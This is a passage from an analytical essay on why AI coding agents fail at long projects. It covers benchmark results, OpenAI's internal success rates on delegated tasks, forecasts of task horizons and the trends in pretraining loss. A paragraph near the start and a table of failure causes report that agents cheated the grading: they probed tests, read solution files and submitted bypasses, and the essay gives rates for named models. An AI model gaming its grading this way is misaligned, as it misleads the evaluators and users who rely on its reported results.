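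- With Claude Code, attempts with the shortest runs of identical tool calls passed 41.9% of the time, and those with the longest passed 3.2%. One attempt in Terminus 2 made the same call 877 times in a row.

The compaction result is unlikely to be luck, since at a pass rate of 8.9% the chance of 71 straight failures is about 0.1%. But agents that are already stuck produce long histories and reach compaction more often, so compaction may not have caused the failures. Repetitive loops still occur, and they too can be either a cause of failure or a symptom of it.

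In 13.8% of attempts, an agent took at least one step towards cheating the grading, for example by probing the tests or reading a solution file. In 10.2%, it submitted work containing a clear bypass. The safeguards caught all 132 of these submissions, so none passed, though the audit can only find cheating that leaves traces. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. A larger context window wouldn't prevent this, and better reasoning might make the bypasses harder to detect.

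In September, *Marathoner* (2026) reported that a model with nine billion weights, trained to keep working through very long tasks, outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Marathon. Persistence therefore seems to depend on training as well as size. But Gemini 3.1 Pro passed under 30%, so a model could beat it and still fail most of the projects. The June scores predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and probably understate what the best agents can do now.

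### Code that passes and code that people accept

A MirrorCode solution can pass every test and still be unreadable, because the tests compare only outputs. On a real project, a maintainer reads a proposed change before deciding whether to merge it into the shared code, and also cares whether it has its own tests and documentation, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to alter later.

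In a 2025 METR study of 18 tasks from open-source projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge. Typical problems were missing tests, missing documentation and poor formatting. The model is old and the sample small, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models, but the study does show why a test score can't replace a maintainer's judgement.

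Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, sees the same gap in companies. He argues that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster, that the benefit to users remains unclear, and that problems with code quality and long-term maintenance are becoming better understood. In his view, AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential. He offers this as a prediction and didn't measure it.

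### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Unlike benchmark tasks, the work that employees delegate to coding agents is not chosen so that a program can score it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures the results of this work. An AI classifier judges from session records whether the agent succeeded, and the company sorts tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain, which could make the agents look more successful than they are if those sessions are mostly ones that call for judgement.

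A second post in November gave success rates without human intervention, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. They might have learned which tasks agents handle well, which would raise the rates even if the models hadn't improved. Or they might have started assigning harder work, in which case the table understates the progress.

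Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That description is too strong, because agents may have completed some of the remaining tasks with help.

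In the six months before the September post, agents needed human intervention at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. If that was still true in October, they succeeded on more than 70% of tasks of that length, counting successes with human help. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the posts.

Researchers find such agents useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would, hypothetically, give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to leading agents. Attendance fell at office hours that some OpenAI teams held to help colleagues with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But researchers interviewed for the November post still criticised agents' research judgement and complained of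 "AI slop".

### Naam's argument about the gap

Naam argues that these workplace figures contradict benchmark time horizons. Naam used OpenAI's data and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to estimate the task length at which agents inside each company succeed 80% of the time. The published ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

To estimate horizons from benchmarks, Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, into horizons like METR's. For models matched to the companies' own, the converted horizons were roughly six to seven hours, 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks needing tasks that a program can mark right or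 wrong, which leaves out most of the mess of real work.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two bands, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's recent 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly changed, which fits Naam's observation that reliability inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predict. However, both 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest task in the data, so they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

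Naam's post responds to three objections, one of which is that ECI may be the wrong index for the conversion. The resulting error could be large, because ECI covers many skills besides long software tasks, and a small difference in the index can become a large difference in hours when horizons grow exponentially. METR's direct measurements don't need this conversion, but they are also uncertain above 16 hours.

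Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The measure isn't a success rate, so it can't be used to confirm or refute the objection. The objection is stronger against the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare each company's agents with the strongest model available anywhere, than against the ratios for matched models.

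Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, for example because the agent lacks access to a system or the researcher's idea doesn't work. Such failures matter most at high success rates. If a fifth of short tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length. If 15% of the tasks in each of OpenAI's bands were impossible, agents would succeed on 54% and 41% of the rest, and the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 33 minutes instead of 16. That accounts for a factor of two, which is far less than the factor of 33 to be explained.

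The hours may also refer to different people's time, which could matter more. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own engineers in Kwa and colleagues' comparison. OpenAI says only that it estimated how long a person would take. If it meant its own researchers, their 12 minutes would correspond to between 1 and 3.6 hours for a newcomer, and the gap to the converted horizon would shrink from 33-fold to between two- and seven-fold.

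Naam is probably right that nobody should expect an agent with a one-week horizon to finish a week of ordinary delegated work reliably. But the factor of 33 also includes a conversion between indexes, an extrapolation to short tasks and possibly two different meanings of an hour, so it doesn't measure how much harder real work is.

### Engineering beyond software

An agent that writes software can usually run the result within seconds. Engineers can't build a bridge or a chip to test each idea, so they do much of their checking in simulators, programs that predict how a design would behave. *EngDesign*, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tests language models on design tasks from nine engineering fields and judges the results by simulation. Because simulation checks how a design performs, a task can have many right answers. For example, two quite different amplifier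 circuits can both reach the required gain within the power limit.

A simulator does calculations that a model might get wrong. An agent choosing the thickness of a steel beam, for example, doesn't need to work out the stress in writing. If its first guess is too thin, the beam fails in the simulation and the agent can try a thicker one. The tests in the database migration work the same way.

But a simulator uses whatever loads and materials the agent enters. If the agent leaves out the weight of snow, or enters the strength of the wrong alloy, a dangerous beam can pass the simulation. The snow load might be in a document that was never in the context window. An experienced engineer might also know, without having read it anywhere, that a particular supplier's parts come out slightly too small.

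The time each attempt takes also changes. An agent that gets a design right half the time needs two attempts on average. That hardly matters if a one-minute simulation can check the design, but if a fault only shows up in a manufactured chip that takes three months to make, two attempts take half a year.

Two of SWE-Marathon's tasks involve programming close to the hardware. In one, the agent arranges the instructions of a program for a custom processor by hand. The program must pass eight correctness checks and finish in under 1,250 clock cycles. In the other, the agent must produce a routine that runs on Nvidia's H100 chip within 10.4 milliseconds. In both tasks, correct code fails if it is too slow. Software can measure speed immediately, so an agent can check its work on these tasks more easily than it can check a decision about what a new processor should be good at.

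### Sorting the causes of failure

Whole projects can fail through missing facts, unused facts and wrong inferences, but also for reasons that don't fit neatly under any of these. The migration could go wrong in all of the following ways:

| Cause | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | the search never finds the billing script | better search |
| Unused fact | the agent has read that times are in Greenwich time but treats them as local | shorter context, reminders |
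| Wrong inference | a caller checks for an error message instead of an empty value | tests, stronger model |
| Unclear goal | nobody has decided whether old records should keep their errors | a question to the engineer |
| Poor judgement | the agent picks an interface that makes later changes slow | review by an experienced person |
| Missing tacit knowledge | staff know that accounts close on the last night of the month, but nobody wrote it down | conversation with the staff |
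| Poor code quality | the agent copies the same routine into 40 files | review, stricter standards |

Language models also lack tacit knowledge, and neither searching the files nor enlarging the context window can supply it.

The most detailed count comes from SWE-Marathon. Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the logs of failed attempts on ten of the projects and assign each a main cause. After they excluded crashes and unclear cases, 526 failures remained:

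| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't work | 219 | 42% |
| Ran out of time | 165 | 31% |
| Cheating | 81 | 15% |
| Stopped too early | 40 | 8% |
| Poor checking of its own work | 21 | 4% |

These categories describe how an attempt ended, not the kind of error that caused it. Code that doesn't work can result from a missing fact, a fact the model had but didn't use, or a faulty inference. An agent may run out of time because it keeps rereading files, and it may reread them because compaction removed their contents or because the model overlooked them. In the Terminus 2 harness, 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call, and 63 of the 83 closely examined timeouts occurred in that harness.

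The classification also has biases. Any sign of cheating put an attempt in the cheating category, even if the code had other faults, and GPT-5.5 was judging some of its own attempts. GPT-5.5 also found that the agent had checked its work poorly in some way in 524 of the 526 failures. This weakness is too common to help distinguish one cause from another, but it suggests that better testing could have exposed many of the faults before the agent submitted its code. Even the cause of gotree's single failed test is unclear, because the agent may never have tried that case on the original program, or may have seen the output and inferred the wrong rule.

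Comparing different kinds of work gives better clues about what limits the models. On MirrorCode, Opus 4.7 nearly completed a program that would take a person at least two weeks, whereas OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. MirrorCode involves far longer histories and many more dependent steps, so the opposite result would be likely if context and logic were the main obstacles in both cases. MirrorCode also removes almost all uncertainty about the goal, requires no tacit knowledge and doesn't grade code quality, and these differences probably explain a good part of the gap. How large a part is unclear, because the comparison uses different companies' models and different ways of estimating human time, and the agent may have remembered parts of gotree.

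In OpenAI's own figures, too, length alone is a poor guide to which tasks agents will fail. Agents did well at monitoring training runs, which can involve reading a great deal of output, but much worse at writing the code that runs models for users, which has to be both correct and fast. The figures don't show how much of the failure came from faulty logic and how much from missing knowledge about OpenAI's systems.

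To separate these causes, researchers could use the logs that Desai and colleagues released to restart a failed attempt just before its first serious mistake, once with the relevant fact repeated in the prompt and once without. If the agent failed both times, the cause would more likely be the inference, the goal or the agent's judgement.

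## Forecasts that the limits would persist or shrink, and how they fared

Finding out why an agent failed takes many repeated runs. Most forecasters have used a simpler measure, the length of the tasks models can finish. Enough time has passed to compare several of their forecasts with results, and some predicted too much progress and others too little.

### Forecasts made between 2024 and 2026

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He expected computing power and efficiency to keep growing, and developers to keep finding better ways to give models tools. François Chollet, who created the ARC visual puzzles, thought language models match patterns from their training and can't reason about new problems, however large they become.

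Test results at the time seemed to support Chollet. Models did badly on ARC, on planning trips and on rearranging coloured blocks. GPT-4 solved 35% of the block problems, and the largest models solved almost none when unrelated words replaced the usual ones. But some of this evidence was poor. One trip-planning problem required stays of five, four and seven days within a 14-day trip, which is possible only if each travel day counts towards both cities.

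Two AI researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, suggested that models weren't reliable enough yet. An agent that fails 5% of its steps completes a 15-step task 46% of the time, and halving the failure rate raises this to 68%. Their explanation has held up well, because later models finished much longer tasks as they became more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's puzzles, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Chollet could still argue that the gain came from reinforcement learning and that size alone would not have been enough. The date Aschenbrenner forecast hasn't arrived yet, but in October OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

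Wyeth (2025) argued in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* that the limit arises because training a model to predict the next token makes it almost impossible for the model to deliberate across many tokens. Wyeth accepted a commenter's point that training does reward a model for preparing for later tokens, because the model can read the internal results it computed at earlier positions. Another commenter added that the fixed number of layers still limits what a model can work out without writing out intermediate steps.

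Wyeth still doubted that long written reasoning would work, because it requires goal-directed thinking that nobody seemed to know how to train. Wyeth also couldn't imagine a language model managing a project that would take a mediocre mid-level employee a week or a month. When asked about a model being the main contributor to a novel and correct paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics, Wyeth wrote that this "would completely change my mind".

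Models have since met that standard. In October 2026, for example, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Wyeth was therefore wrong about long reasoning. The doubt about week-long or month-long projects has held up better. Models can finish such work when a program can check the result, but they are much less reliable on ordinary delegated tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring time horizons of eight hours by mid-2025. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of only 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that growth had sped up somewhat, but without a sudden jump, and gave less weight to the shortest timelines.

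*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Commenters on tdo's post about GPT-5 noted that the scenario's faster curve reached a time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

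Growth then became faster than Greenblatt had measured. The table extends GPT-5's horizon at the 2025 rate, doubling every 135 days, and compares the result with METR's estimates:

| Date | At the 2025 rate | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4 hours | 4 hours 50 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 6 hours | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 25 hours | about a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |

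In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was just under five hours, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. That implied a doubling about every five months, between METR's old estimate of seven months and the faster recent rate. Opus 4.6 covered more than half of the forecast growth within weeks, and by March Cotra called the forecast too conservative.

It is hard to say how far off Cotra's forecast was. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in METR's human times could raise or lower any horizon by a factor of 2.3. For a horizon of one 40-hour week, that gives a range of 17 to 92 hours, which includes Cotra's 24.

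### How scaling could reduce each kind of failure

Scaling can mean a larger or better first stage of training, more reinforcement learning, or more computation on each task. Each has different effects on missing facts, unused facts and wrong inferences.

**Lower pretraining loss.** Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss on a text of $N$ tokens is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

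where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is $e^L$. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that other methods mostly use intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. For example, to predict a function call in the 31st file of the database migration, a model may have to use a definition from another file and work out what it implies. A model with a lower loss should therefore leave fewer relevant facts unused and make fewer wrong inferences, but it can't supply a private fact that never entered its context window.

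But the loss is an average, and the tokens that determine whether a program works may be rare. If one token in 1,000 depends on a distant fact, and a better model raises that token's probability from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.0022.

More reinforcement learning on long tasks could reduce all three kinds of failure, because an agent earns its reward on such a task only if it finds the necessary facts, uses them and draws the right conclusions. But the model must sometimes succeed to learn. DeepSeek's method compares 16 attempts at a task. If the model's success rate is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is only 15%. At a 10% success rate, it is 81%. Progress on tasks of one length can therefore make longer tasks usable for training.

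An agent with a larger token budget per task can search more files and check more of its conclusions, which should reduce missing facts and wrong inferences. But it also builds up a longer history, so it may overlook more of what it has read unless the harness manages the context well.

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes between models that benefit from extra computation only up to the most they used per task in training and models that keep improving beyond that point. Tillman calls the ability to keep improving compute extrapolation, and expects better context management and teams of agents to extend it. A model with this ability could finish tasks longer than any in its training.

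### What the loss data show

OpenAI measures its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

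Most of that improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

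The flat part of the curve is more informative about the limits on context and reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5, released between them, had a time horizon 34 times as long as GPT-4's. Most of the growth in that period must therefore have come from training after pretraining, written reasoning and better harnesses.

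Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI says it had little held-out text to test on. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that fits more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so the loss can rise even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, progress around 2024 would look smaller than it was. But a change in 2024 can't explain why the loss began to fall faster in 2026.

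### Why loss misses much of what models can do

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and argued that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the comparisons, which use Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
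|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four, but o1 and o3 scored higher because they had learned to reason at length. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects to OpenAI's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. A company could change its loss by altering the training mixture or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

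The opposite puzzle appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but capability indexes didn't rise any faster. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a hypothesis to explain this in a note of 5 December. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ in how well they use extra output tokens as well as in how well they predict text, and the balance between the two abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Benchmarks let a model write as much as it needs, so better use of tokens can raise scores while the loss hardly moves.

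Suppose a model tries a problem repeatedly and can recognise a correct answer. If each try succeeds 10% of the time, 20 tries give an 88% chance of success. A better model that succeeds on 20% of tries needs only ten to reach 89%. A benchmark with no token limit would give both models almost the same score, although the better one needs half as many tries.

Some of OpenAI's improvement may have gone into cheaper answers in this way. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), which compares models in head-to-head coding contests, found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol used fewer reasoning and output tokens per task than their predecessors. That fits METR's explanation, though a decision by OpenAI to save money would have the same effect.

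### Delayed research or help from AI

The reason OpenAI's loss began to fall faster affects what to expect in 2027. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company may have applied a backlog of research all at once. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. The company could then have used computing power it already had for several larger training runs in quick succession. On this account, people did the research, and the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone.

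Anthropic's data give this explanation some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, and that Anthropic's later speed-up was less clear. This would make sense if Anthropic had no backlog to catch up on. But Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which a delay at OpenAI can't explain.

The alternative is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and judged that help from AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

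nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that continued into 2026, offers a different reading of the same speed-up. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once by about the same amount, so Anthropic may just have reached large-scale reinforcement learning later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because they weren't yet good enough. This is a serious alternative to METR's judgement, though METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not.

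### The case that some limits will remain

A stronger version of the sceptics' case is that models don't retain what they learn from experience, that training works mainly where a program can check the answer, and that longer tasks cost too much. This case doesn't depend on the older claim that models can't reason through long tasks.

In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, popularized the objection that models don't learn from experience as people do. A new engineer gets better at a job over months, but a model's weights stay fixed while it works. Suppose an agent on the migration fills 900,000 tokens in each of 200 sessions a year, for a total of 180 million. If it keeps 20,000 tokens of notes, it retains one token for every 9,000. The notes may record that the billing script broke twice, but they are less likely to preserve a sense of where the program tends to break.

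Supporters of scaling can reply that most experience isn't worth keeping, and that models have become better at using notes and summaries. The agent that nearly rebuilt gotree worked for 14 hours without any change to its weights. Companies also train new models every few months, and the training can cover what earlier models got wrong. These replies show that long projects don't always need lasting learning, but not that an agent improves over a year at one company as an engineer does. Better summaries also can't preserve knowledge that nobody put into words.

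**Training on checkable tasks.** Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. It found no such speed-up on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of setting, so the gains may depend on what developers train for. Models also designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

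A related argument is that the speed-up could be temporary. Reinforcement learning started small and grew quickly until it used about as much computing power as pretraining. That catch-up can happen only once, so growth might return to its older rate.

Optimists can reply that WeirdML scores kept rising steadily, so models still improved on a task that training hadn't targeted. Horizons on METR's tasks were also still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026, more than two years after the first speed-up. But those tasks are checkable too, so this evidence can't settle whether judgement will improve as fast.

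Pretraining needs text but no answer key, so it might help with work that a program can't check. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small models. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data matters this much and developers run short of good text, pretraining progress could slow. Patel and Han say they have no particular reason to expect a slowdown, and they add that data quality may matter less for large models. Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could speed up improvements in data by testing them experimentally.

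Toby Ord has argued that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as a person. If longer horizons come mainly from spending more tokens, companies may be unable to afford them. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this, and one of its readers suggested comparing how fast costs and horizons double. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the cost of a task at the horizon doubles every six months, the cost per hour of human work falls by 60% a year. If the task cost doubles every three months instead, the cost per hour rises by 59% a year.

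The near-complete rebuild of gotree cost $251. Epoch AI estimated that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks for the work, which would cost $4,000 to $34,000 at $50 an hour. Even with several failed attempts, the model would have been cheaper. But this is one unusually successful case, and the comparison leaves out the cost of people checking the work, which may be higher when the task has no tests.

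### Results to check in 2027

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. The sceptics named here have given no comparable figures for that year, but the two positions lead to different expectations. In the table, the fast case continues the rates of 2026. The slow case returns horizons to doubling every seven months and the loss to its decline before 2026, and halves the recent growth in the odds that OpenAI's agents succeed:

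| Measure | Late 2026 | A year later, fast case | A year later, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | about one working week | about ten weeks | about three weeks |
| OpenAI's loss on its own code, starting from 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI agents' unaided success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 35% | 83% | 62% |

Future progress can also help distinguish between the explanations for the recent speed-up. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly. If Anthropic's speed-up came from reinforcement learning, its models should keep improving at their new rate. If AI is speeding up research, progress should accelerate again at more than one company as the models improve.

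None of these measures tests lasting learning. A company could give an agent 100 comparable repairs on one codebase, letting it keep notes throughout, and give the same repairs in random order to copies that start without notes. If the agent with notes does increasingly better than the copies, the objection weakens. If its lead stops growing after a few repairs while engineers on the same codebase keep improving, the objection stands.
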